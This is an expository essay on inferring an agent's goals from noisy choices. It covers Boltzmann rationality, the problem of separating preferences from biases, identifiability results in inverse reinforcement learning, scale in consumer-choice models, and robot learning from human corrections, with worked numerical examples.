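| Goal | Values of the options | Log-likelihood with β fixed at 5 | Best-fitting β | Log-likelihood at that β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | −50.27 | 0.69 | −20.79 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | −20.89 | 6.93 | −20.79 |
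| C | 0, 1, 1 | −63.93 | −0.69 | −20.79 |

With β fixed at 5, goal B leads goal A by about 29 nats, or nearly 6 trillion to 1. At that β, an agent with goal A would pick the first option 98.7% of the time and an agent with goal B 45% of the time. The real agent picked it 50% of the time. If the observer fits β separately for each goal, the lead disappears. Both goals then give the options probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, which match the record exactly, so more choices in the same proportions would leave them tied.

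An observer who puts a prior on β will still get an answer, but the prior determines it. Suppose the two goals start out equally likely and β has an exponential prior with a mean of 1. Many choices in these proportions would favour A by about 51 to 1, because this prior makes a β of 6.93 improbable. A prior spread evenly over the logarithm of β would leave the goals equally likely.

Confusing A with B is often harmless. B's values are A's values divided by 10, plus 0.3, so both goals rank the options in the same way, and an observer can still tell which option the agent prefers. But the choices can't show whether the agent cares a lot and chooses carelessly, or cares a little and chooses carefully. That difference would matter to someone dividing a scarce resource between two people according to how much each wants it.

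Goal C is a more serious problem because it reverses A's ranking. With a β of −0.69, it fits the choices as well as the other two goals. Shejole and colleagues could detect a negative β by comparing each crowd worker with the others. With a single agent, the choices alone can't show whether β is positive or negative.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's abilities, limitations and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π.

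Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's policy π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Even then, every reward function is compatible with π under some planner, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward it receives. For example, a chess player who always finds the strongest move could be a very good player trying to win or an extraordinarily bad one trying to lose.

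This also limits what a helper can safely do for the agent. For any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function the observer can't rule out under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve the problem. In every position and against every opponent, a player who wants to lose but always picks the worst move for losing will behave like a skilled player who wants to win.

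When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this preference would identify the right planner and reward. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability.

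They construct three pairs that fit any policy but are useless as accounts of what the agent wants:

- The agent has no preferences. Its reward is always zero, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for the action that π recommends and 0 for any other, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does. Its reward is −1 for the recommended action and 0 for any other, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

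All three pairs are almost as short as any compatible pair can be. A program that contains a compatible planner and reward can generate π by running the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of the three needs only that shortest program and a few extra lines. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, because someone could design a language that gives the intended pair a one-character name.

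Simplicity also can't distinguish an ordinary planner-reward pair from one with the opposite reward. For any compatible pair (p, R), reversing the reward and making the planner undo the reversal gives another compatible pair of nearly the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as part of complexity doesn't help. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

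The remaining step is to show that the intended pair, the one people would consider a sensible account of the agent, is more complex than these alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. One is that a complete planner would have to include the size of every effect of human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates preferences from errors, but they have not found one.

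### How much of the simplicity argument survives

One objection is that the same reasoning would count against physics, where scientists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. It is easy to construct useless combinations that fit everything that has ever happened, such as an empty initial universe with a "law" that lists every later event. These are almost as short as any combination that fits, yet many scientists expect simplicity to favour the real laws.

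The objection works because the first half of the argument shows only that the useless pairs are close to the shortest possible, so the intended pair might still be the shortest. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour represents a goal and plans how to reach it, each useless pair contains that whole program plus a few extra lines, so it is slightly longer. The complexity of human biases doesn't rule this out, because any program that reproduces human behaviour has to reproduce the effects of those biases.

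A later post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, restates the case by arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the observer has to add some. This is true, but the extra information doesn't make the intended pair more complex. The laws of physics also contain information that the history of the universe doesn't, since they determine what would have happened in other circumstances, yet the shortest description of that history may still use those laws.

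The objection therefore weakens the conjecture but doesn't affect the theorem. It also doesn't show that choosing the simplest pair would recover the intended one. That would require the shortest program for human behaviour to divide neatly into a goal and a planner, and the brain may not work that way. Even if it did, the intended pair might be only a few bits simpler than the others. A 10-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, and further observations would never improve those odds because all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

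The mirror image is the hardest explanation to exclude by preferring simplicity, because a program that searches for the lowest value is about as short as one that searches for the highest. An observer can exclude it with the additional assumption that agents tend to choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as a preference or as reasonable behaviour. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's goals.

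Information from inside the agent may also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to call, which ends the hand and pays the winner. Bob has been playing confidently, as he might if he held the only cards that could beat hers. Alice may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would have to know what the program's variables stood for, and working out the equivalent for a human brain would be much harder.

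### What a Boltzmann policy reveals

Researchers who use a skill variable avoid most of this ambiguity by considering only a narrow family of planners. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) determines how much ambiguity remains when the agent follows the Boltzmann model exactly and the observer knows β and has unlimited data. The paper proves that two reward functions produce the same policy only if they differ by a combination of two kinds of change.

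One is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. This works like a deposit that the agent receives on entering a state and repays on leaving it. Over a whole run, the later terms cancel and leave only −Φ(s) for the state where the run began. Every action value in that state therefore falls by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same.

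The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. An action that gives 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise is worth the same to the agent as one that always gives 5. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state.

Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment where the observer watched the agent. If the agent is Boltzmann and β is known, an observer with unlimited data can therefore determine everything about the goal that matters there, including the relative strength of each preference. The agent's error rate shows how much better one option is than another, which an observer could not learn if the agent always picked the better one. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

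*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when the observer's assumptions are wrong. If only the assumed β is wrong, the inferred reward is the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, the true β divided by the assumed one. For example, if an agent has goal A and a β of 0.69, an observer who assumes 6.93 will infer goal B, which ranks the options in the same order as A. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in β alone is the only kind of error in the Boltzmann model that always preserves the ranking of policies.

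An observer who needs to know only which policy is best can rely on a weaker assumption, that the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. Even this assumption fails in some chess positions, where most beginners choose a bad move that looks good.

These theorems seem to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that too high a β can lead to the wrong goal. But Skalse and Abate let the inferred reward take any size, so it can shrink to compensate for too high a β, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' observer had to choose from a list of 1,000 candidate rewards. Suppose the list contains the correct goal, A, and a goal D that assigns the options values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. With β fixed at 5, the log-likelihood of the 20 choices is about 27 nats higher under D than under A, even though D ranks the second option first and the agent picked it only a quarter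 of the time. The list has no smaller version of A, so the observer chooses D, whose weak preferences fit the agent's inconsistency better.

The remaining ambiguity matters more when someone uses the inferred reward in a new environment. If an action leads to each of two outcomes half the time, rewards of 10 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 5 and 5, because both average 5. If the first outcome's probability rises to 90%, the first pair averages 9 and the second still averages 5. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial environments, even a small change in how actions affect the world, or in the discount factor, removes any guarantee of finding the best policy.

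They also prove that a small mistake about either of these can cause a large error in the inferred reward. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that such errors are common. But getting β right isn't enough, because if an observer misjudges how heavily an agent discounts the future, adjusting β isn't guaranteed to correct the mistake.

Limited foresight creates ambiguity even when the observer models that limit correctly. For example, an agent that plans only two steps ahead might stand at a fork between two long corridors, each with a prize at the far end and no side doors. At the fork, the prizes are too far away for it to consider, and once inside a corridor it has no choices left. Its behaviour is therefore the same whatever the prizes are worth, so the observer can't learn which corridor would be better for it. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse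 Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this problem is general among agents with a fixed planning horizon and many others whose discounting isn't exponential.

For some of these agents, it is unclear what acting skilfully would mean. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. An observer could treat going home as a failure to carry out the plan, or treat the purchase as a failure to predict what the agent would later want.

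### Scale and taste in consumer choice

Economists who study consumer choice face the same problem under different names. A person's *tastes* are the weights they give to features such as price and travel time. Their *scale*, which corresponds to β, multiplies all of these weights. Some researchers have tried to measure how much of the variation between people comes from each.

Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that choice data alone can't separate differences in how consistently people choose, called scale, from differences in how much they care about each attribute. If one traveller's estimated weights on time and cost are both twice another's, the first may choose more consistently or may care twice as much about both. Across a population, differences in scale make all of a person's weights larger or smaller together.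 This makes the weights correlated, so a model that lets weights correlate freely already includes differences in scale.

Hess and Rose illustrate this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, each between two routes that differed in time and cost. In a model where the weights were normally distributed and could correlate, adding a separate scale variable improved the log-likelihood by about 307 nats. Earlier researchers would have taken this as evidence that people differed in scale. But when Hess and Rose used a lognormal distribution, which allows only positive values and has a long upper tail, the same addition improved the log-likelihood by less than 3 nats.

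The scale variable added no flexibility in the second case because multiplying two lognormal variables gives another lognormal variable. Multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one gives a new shape, which happened to fit the data better. The lognormal model without a scale variable fitted better than the normal model with one. A large improvement in prediction therefore doesn't show that a skill variable measures skill.

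The choice of model also affected the inferred tastes. A model that gave everyone the same weights and the same scale valued an hour's travel time at 37.91 kroner. Letting people differ in scale, but not in taste, improved the fit by 1,121 nats and reduced the estimate to 8.65 kroner. For a single Boltzmann agent, the ratio between two weights doesn't depend on scale. But this model treated every difference between people as a difference in scale, including any real differences in how they valued time and money.

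Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, refine the argument by treating scale as one of several possible sources of correlation between weights. For example, anglers who value plentiful fish highly also tend to value attractive surroundings highly. A model with 10 weights needs 45 numbers to describe all the correlations between them, but popular models of scale use only one. That number then reflects all the sources of correlation in the data, as far as a single number can.

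Hess and Train describe a weak test that is still possible. A researcher can fit both the full model and the restricted one, then test the restriction. If the test doesn't reject it, the correlations are consistent with the pattern that scale differences alone would produce. But other causes could produce the same pattern, and the data may be too limited to detect a departure from it.

A better solution is to use separate information about scale. Hess and Rose recommend relating scale to measurable facts about the person or the choice, or to additional measurements, but they warn that such measures may still capture something other than scale. In goal inference, a chess rating from earlier games serves a similar purpose.

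### Noise that can explain any choice

β has a fixed and rather rigid effect on choices. A more flexible account of noise might seem safer, but it can remove the connection between goals and behaviour altogether. The clearest demonstration concerns *quantal response equilibrium*, a theory of games that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. Each player's expectations also correctly allow for the noise in the others' choices. The theory became popular because it often fits the results of experiments very well.

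Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that a good fit in one game is not evidence for quantal response equilibrium without further assumptions about the errors. Even if the errors average zero and are independent of one another, the theory can match any pattern of choices in which every action has some chance of being chosen, as long as the error distributions may differ between actions. The same is true if all the errors have the same distribution but may depend on one another.

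An example with two options shows how the construction works. Suppose the blue option is worth 1 point less than the orange one, but an agent picks blue 90% of the time. This can happen if the agent judges orange correctly but overestimates blue by 1.5 points 90% of the time and underestimates it by 13.5 points the other 10%. The average error is zero, because 0.9 × 1.5 equals 0.1 × 13.5. But nine times in ten, blue looks half a point better than orange, so the agent chooses it. An observer who allowed for this kind of noise could not conclude from these choices that the agent preferred blue.

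The theorem applies to choices by one person as well as to games. Haile and colleagues point out that an observer who doesn't know the payoffs can't learn anything about them from the choices in a single game. This matters less in laboratory experiments, where the researchers set the payoffs, but in goal inference the payoffs are what the observer wants to find.

Most applications avoid the problem by assuming that the errors are independent draws from one particular distribution, which gives the Boltzmann model. With three actions and known payoffs, changing β can then produce only a narrow range of choice probabilities. Haile and colleagues also suggest weaker conditions. If swapping the errors between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged, better actions must be more likely. If the joint distribution stays the same when payoffs change, raising one action's expected payoff while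 holding the others constant can't make that action less likely.

### Assumptions that restore identification

An observer can remove the tie between goals A and B by listing the candidate goals in advance on a fixed scale. If every goal must give the best option 1 point and the worst 0, B becomes identical to A, and the 20 choices determine a β of 0.69. The estimate then combines how carefully the agent chooses with how much it cares. Other methods normalise rewards and also specify in advance how suboptimal the agent may be. A fixed scale does not help with goals missing from the list.

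Requiring β to be positive allows more data to distinguish goal A from goal C, which was impossible when β could be negative. Goal C now fits best as β approaches zero, where choices are random and the log-likelihood of the 20 choices is −21.97. Goal A's lead is only 1.2 nats, or about 3 to 1. After 200 choices in the same proportions, it is almost 12 nats, or about 130,000 to 1.

The observer also has to assume that the agent makes only certain kinds of error. The Boltzmann model and budget-limited search are two such assumptions, and each allows only a small fraction of the planners that Armstrong and Mindermann consider. A narrower set of planners makes the goal easier to identify but is more likely to exclude the agent's actual planner. If it does, the observer may settle on a single wrong answer even with unlimited data.

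Within a restricted family, observing the agent in several environments can separate explanations that predict the same behaviour in one of them, as the easy layout did in the two-exit maze. It can also reduce the ambiguity from S′-redistribution, because two reward functions with the same average under one set of odds may have different averages under another. But if B is a smaller copy of A in every environment and β is unrestricted, the two goals fit the behaviour equally well however many environments the observer tries.

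An option with a known value can distinguish these two explanations. Suppose the agent gets a fourth option that is worth 0.5 points under either goal. It would choose this option 26% of the time with goal A and a β of 0.69, but 50% of the time with goal B and a β of 6.93.

All such comparisons assume that the agent's errors follow the same rule in each environment, but Haile and colleagues cite experiments that cast doubt on this. One formal test rejected a single noise distribution across versions of a game with different payoffs, and other studies found that the best-fitting noise changed as players gained experience. An observer who assumes that players' skill stays the same between games may mistake a change in skill for a change of goal.

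## How a fitted skill variable can hide a different goal

The reverse mistake, absorption, happens most easily when the agent's true goal is missing from the observer's list of possible goals. The observer then has to explain the behaviour with some other goal, and fits the skill variable to account for whatever that goal fails to predict.

### A shopper who avoids nuts

Suppose a shopper buys 100 items, each time choosing between two brands, one of which costs a euro less. The observer's list of candidate goals includes candidate A, "pay as little as possible", but not the shopper's true goal, which is to avoid nuts and otherwise pay as little as possible. In 80 of the pairs, the cheaper brand is free of nuts and the shopper buys it. In the other 20, only the cheaper brand contains nuts, so the shopper buys the more expensive one.

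Under A, the cheaper brand is worth 1 point more in every pair. The best-fitting β makes the predicted share of purchases of the cheaper brand equal to the observed 80%, so σ(β) = 0.8 and β = ln 4, or about 1.39. The log-likelihood is 80 ln 0.8 + 20 ln 0.2, or about −50.

| Explanation | Log-likelihood of the 100 choices |
|---|---|
| A, with a 1% error rate (β = 4.6) | −92.9 |
| Random choice (β = 0) | −69.3 |
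| A, with β fitted (β = 1.39) | −50.0 |
| The true goal, with a 1% error rate | −1.0 |

The true goal leads by 49 nats, or about 2 × 10²¹ to 1, so an observer who had listed it as a candidate would find it immediately. Without it, the observer would see little wrong with "A, with β = 1.39". That explanation beats random choice by more than 200 million to 1, and it plausibly describes a thrifty shopper who is sometimes careless. Thousands more purchases in the same proportions would leave β at 1.39 and make the observer more certain of that value.

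An observer who assumed a 1% error rate would have noticed a problem, because goal A would then score below random choice. Fitting β removes this warning. The observer can always set β to zero, which models the agent as choosing at random, so no candidate goal can score below random choice, however often the agent acts against it.

Where the errors fall is still a clue. If A were correct, every pair would have the same 20% chance of an error, so only about 4 of the 20 pairs with nuts in the cheaper brand would have one. In fact all 20 do. If 20 errors were scattered at random over 100 pairs, the chance of this would be about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰. The fitted β depends only on the number of errors, so the observer has to check separately where they fall.

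### Low rationality as a warning

Robotics researchers have used a fitted β to detect missing goals. If a person looks irrational under every goal in a robot's model, the model may be missing the person's actual goal. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), a person walked to two goals in the robot's model, then back to her starting point, which was not in the model. Her walk back therefore looked irrational under that model. A robot that inferred β from her movements kept about as far from her as robots with a fixed high or low β, but finished its own route several seconds faster.

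Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea from destinations to preferences about how a robot should do a task. A person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. Each goal hypothesis θ is a set of weights on three features: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from the laptop. The robot considers 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and begins with the same probability for all 171 pairs. After each demonstration x, it updates its joint belief b:

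new b(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × b(θ, β), where P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C(x))

C(x) is the cost of path x, the sum of its features weighted by θ. The robot estimates how good the person's path was by comparing it with 1,500 other paths. The researchers fixed the scale of the weights by giving every θ the same overall size.

Bobu and colleagues call β *situational confidence*, a measure of how well the robot can explain the person's behaviour with the goals it considers. If the most probable β is below a threshold under every goal, the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration. Ignoring it follows from the mathematics, because when β is close to zero, all goals predict nearly the same behaviour and the robot's beliefs about the goal hardly change.

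Twelve people gave demonstrations in four cases.

| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The correct goal with a high β, for 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No particular goal, with a low β under all of them |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop" with a high β for some paths, no particular goal for others |
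| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the correct goal from all 12 |

A low β was a useful warning in the second case, but the other cases show that β is hard to interpret. When people were avoiding the laptop, the most probable β was 100 for one good demonstration but only about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. So β can be moderate even when the goal is correct.

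In the third case, the warning sometimes failed. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it well away from the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal. When it combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence fell, although it still rated avoiding the laptop as the most likely goal by a small margin.

The fourth case is the most ambiguous. The robot measured closeness to the table by summing the cup's distance from it along the whole path, so the ideal path lowered the cup at once and kept it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually. Bobu and colleagues treat these paths as noisy demonstrations of the right goal and note that people preferred a smoother, more natural movement. If they did, part of what the robot treated as noise was a preference that its three features did not represent well.

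### Correcting a moving robot

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a woman pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, so it registers only that the push brought the arm nearer the table, and it wrongly learns to move closer to the table in future.

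Full joint inference takes too long during a push, so both papers estimate β from wasted effort:

estimated β = k / (2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets the penalty on effort. If the woman had wanted the arm closer to the table, a gentle downward push would have been enough. Her sideways push took much more force, so the estimated β is low and the robot infers that she probably meant something else.

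To calibrate the method, the researchers asked 12 more people to push the robot to correct particular features. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature (p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for features outside the model but varied widely for those in it, since some people pushed more efficiently than others. The robot used these two distributions to estimate how likely a new push was to concern a feature in its model, and learned less from pushes that probably didn't.

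The main user study involved another 12 people and four tasks. In two tasks, the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of mistake, the robot knew about the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant used both the new method and a standard one that kept β fixed and learned fully from every push.

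When the robot's model lacked the feature, the robot never learned the missing goal, but it was less likely to learn a false one with the new method. With that method, the robot's paths were significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and the inferred weights changed less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the model included the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods (p = 0.9991 and 0.16). Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted.

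A low β under every goal therefore suggests that something is wrong with the model, but the cause could be a missing goal or a clumsy person pursuing a listed one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. A robot deciding whether to learn from a push can reasonably ignore the push either way. But an observer trying to find the person's goal needs to know the cause, because they should extend the list if a goal is missing, but keep the listed goal and lower their estimate of skill if the person is clumsy.

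Bobu and colleagues also concede that a richer list of goals can hide the problem, because a wrong goal may fit well enough for the remaining mismatch to look like slight noise. If the shopper's observer adds "buy the brand with plainer packaging" to the list, and this happens to match 90 of the 100 purchases, the best-fitting β rises to 2.2. The shopper then looks more rational, even though the inferred goal is still wrong. They recommend collecting more data from more varied situations, since a wrong goal is less likely to fit all of them. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) uses the same kind of estimate in a remote-controlled robot, to measure how well the robot's known tasks explain what its operator is doing.

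### Inattention and indifference

A single β implies that a person is equally careful about every aspect of a task. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own value:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ), summed over the features

Here φᵢ is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Someone who carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances may not care about the laptop, which makes θᵢ zero, or may be concentrating on keeping the cup upright, which makes βᵢ zero. Both explanations predict the same behaviour because the predictions depend only on the product of θᵢ and βᵢ. This more flexible skill variable can therefore hide a difference in goals that affects a single feature, even when the person seems careful about everything else.

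Merker and colleagues look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. They set the threshold by simulating demonstrators who do or don't try to control each feature. High variation shows that the person wasn't controlling the feature, but not why. The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. To avoid asking about irrelevant objects, it can first use a language model to judge which features people would normally care about. Its inference then depends partly on common-sense assumptions about human goals.

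In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the inferred reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of scores. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after people had watched the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. The gain was small and depended on the robot giving extra weight to the named feature, which it did only after an explanation. The study shows that naming a neglected feature can produce more useful demonstrations. But participants had been told that all four features mattered, so the study doesn't test whether the robot would recognise real indifference to a feature.

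### Noise mistaken for a preference

Assuming that everyone is equally skilled prevents a skill variable from hiding a difference in goals, but it leads to the opposite error of mistaking a difference in skill for a difference in goals. Several studies had found that people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that these people were instead making more mistakes, which the risk tests recorded as caution.

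Andersson and colleagues' 2013 working paper describes two online experiments. Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of Danish adults aged 18 to 80, and 2,334 people completed the first experiment. A year later, 1,396 of them completed the second. Each experiment included ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, each with two equally likely prizes. The safer lottery stayed the same while the riskier one became more attractive, so a careful person would normally start with the safer one and switch once. Andersson and colleagues measured risk aversion by counting the safe choices.

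Suppose a person would make n safe choices if they were careful, but chooses at random in a fraction e of the decisions. On average, they will make

n + e(5 − n)

safe choices. Errors therefore move the total towards 5, the middle of the scale. Whether this makes the person look more or less cautious depends on the prizes. The table includes an example of a person whose utility from a prize of x is proportional to x^0.75, which corresponds to the average risk aversion in the study.

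| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes in the safer lottery (Danish crowns) | 30 or 50 | 25 or 45 |
| Prizes in the riskier lottery, first choice | 5 or 60 | 5 or 40 |
| Prizes in the riskier lottery, tenth choice | 5 or 220 | 5 or 215 |
| Safe choices if the example person is careful | 3 | 6 |
| Average if they choose at random 40% of the time | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| People included in the analysis | 1,756 | 1,142 |
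| Correlation between cognitive score and safe choices | −0.073 | +0.114 |

The cognitive test consisted of 20 puzzles in which people completed a pattern of symbols. People with higher scores made fewer safe choices in the first experiment, as earlier studies would suggest, but more in the second. Both correlations were small but statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001), and the same reversal appeared among the 905 people included in both analyses. If cognitive ability were related only to risk aversion and not to errors, changing the prizes should not have reversed the correlation.

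Andersson and colleagues also estimated risk aversion and noise together from 27,920 choices. When they assumed the same noise for everyone, the risk-aversion parameter was 0.008 lower for each additional puzzle solved (standard error 0.005). When they let noise vary with cognitive score and other characteristics, that difference shrank to 0.004 (standard error 0.004), while the noise parameter was 0.009 lower per puzzle (standard error 0.001). The original relationship with risk aversion was barely significant, so its disappearance is less convincing than the reversal between experiments.

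Some differences in preferences remained with the more flexible noise parameter. Agreeable people and those open to new experiences still appeared more averse to risk, by about as much as before. Older people's tendency to be less averse to risk became significant only when noise could also vary with age, because their noisier choices had partly hidden it.

*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible overall relationship between cognitive ability and risk aversion. It attributes the apparent relationships to task design. In one widely used list of 20 choices, someone indifferent to risk would gamble about 15 times, while someone choosing at random would gamble about 10 times and so look cautious. An earlier meta-analysis it cites found a small relationship for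 gambles involving only gains, so some real effect may remain.

In the Danish data, one experiment alone could not have shown whether noise or preferences caused the correlation. Comparing two experiments was informative because errors pushed their results in opposite directions, while there was no obvious reason for a person's attitude to risk to change.

### Patterns in the errors

After fitting a goal and a skill level, an observer can check whether the skill level is hiding a different goal. The simplest way is to see whether the remaining errors cluster. Errors from choice noise should be more common when the options are close in value, but otherwise unpredictable. The shopper's errors all occur when the cheaper brand contains nuts, a pattern that the fitted skill level β can't explain.

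With only a few errors, an observer can easily find a pattern by chance. Suppose the observer records 1,000 attributes of the products, each present in a random half of the pairs. With 5 errors, about 31 attributes will be present in all 5 by chance. With 20 errors, the expected number falls to about 0.001. The check also fails if the observer never recorded the relevant attribute, such as whether a product contains nuts.

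The observer can also use a flexible predictor to search for patterns. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) proposes training a machine-learning model on a large set of human choices, then comparing its predictions with those of a simpler psychological model. The simpler model should be penalised only for predictable errors. For the shopper, a flexible model that learned the pattern might give each purchase of the more expensive brand a probability of 99%, while "A, with β = 1.39" gives it 20%. The observer could then examine those purchases, where the two models differ by 1.6 nats each.

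Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated this process in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. In their data, people used ratings from four experts of differing reliability to judge which of two products was better. The researchers used Centaur, a model trained on many psychology experiments, to find predictable choices that a simple model of decision-making had missed. A language model then rewrote the simple model to account for these choices. After five rounds, the best version predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Many of the revised models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert.

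That result also shows that finding clusters counts against purely random error but doesn't establish a different goal, which is the main limit of looking for them. The revised models described how people combined the ratings, and nothing suggested that the participants wanted anything other than to pick the better product. Predictable errors can therefore come from a decision strategy, a false belief or, as probably happens in chess, a gap in someone's knowledge.

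### Repetition, stakes and difficulty

Repeating a situation tests randomness more directly. If "A, with β = 1.39" were correct, a shopper offered the same pair ten times would buy the cheaper brand about eight times. If the cheaper brand contained nuts, the shopper who avoids nuts would buy the more expensive one all ten times. Under A, the chance of that is about 1 in 10 million.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with language models, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. They divided the models' error into *bias*, the part that is consistent across attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes between them. On science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models made more consistent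 errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones.

Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance with random failure. But a model that gives the same wrong answer to a science question 30 times may hold a false belief rather than pursue a wrong objective. Measuring bias also requires a known correct answer, which an observer doesn't have when the agent's goal is unknown. The observer can still measure variance without one, and so check whether the agent's choices are as inconsistent as the fitted β implies.

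The observer can also check whether errors become rarer as the stakes rise. With a β of 1.39, the model predicts an error rate of 20% when the brands differ by one euro, 6% when they differ by two, and 1.5% when they differ by three. A shopper with a nut allergy would keep buying the more expensive brand at all three price differences. But someone who only mildly dislikes nuts might pay one extra euro and not three, so their "errors" would also become rarer. And a chess player who can't see a winning combination will miss it however important the game is. The test is therefore more reliable for detecting departures from the Boltzmann model than for identifying their cause.

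Making the task easier reduces mistakes caused by a lack of skill. If the shopper might be misreading prices, the observer can print them in larger type. If the shopper keeps buying the same things, misreading becomes a poor explanation. But the observer has to know what the agent finds difficult. A shopper who wrongly believes that the more expensive brand comes in a bigger packet would keep making the same mistake even with larger type.

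### Errors that serve another goal

If the errors persist, the observer can ask what the agent gains from them. All 20 of the shopper's errors avoid nuts, which suggests adding "avoid nuts" to the list of possible goals. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, most of the language model's non-optimal moves went towards a useless key, which is a similar clue.

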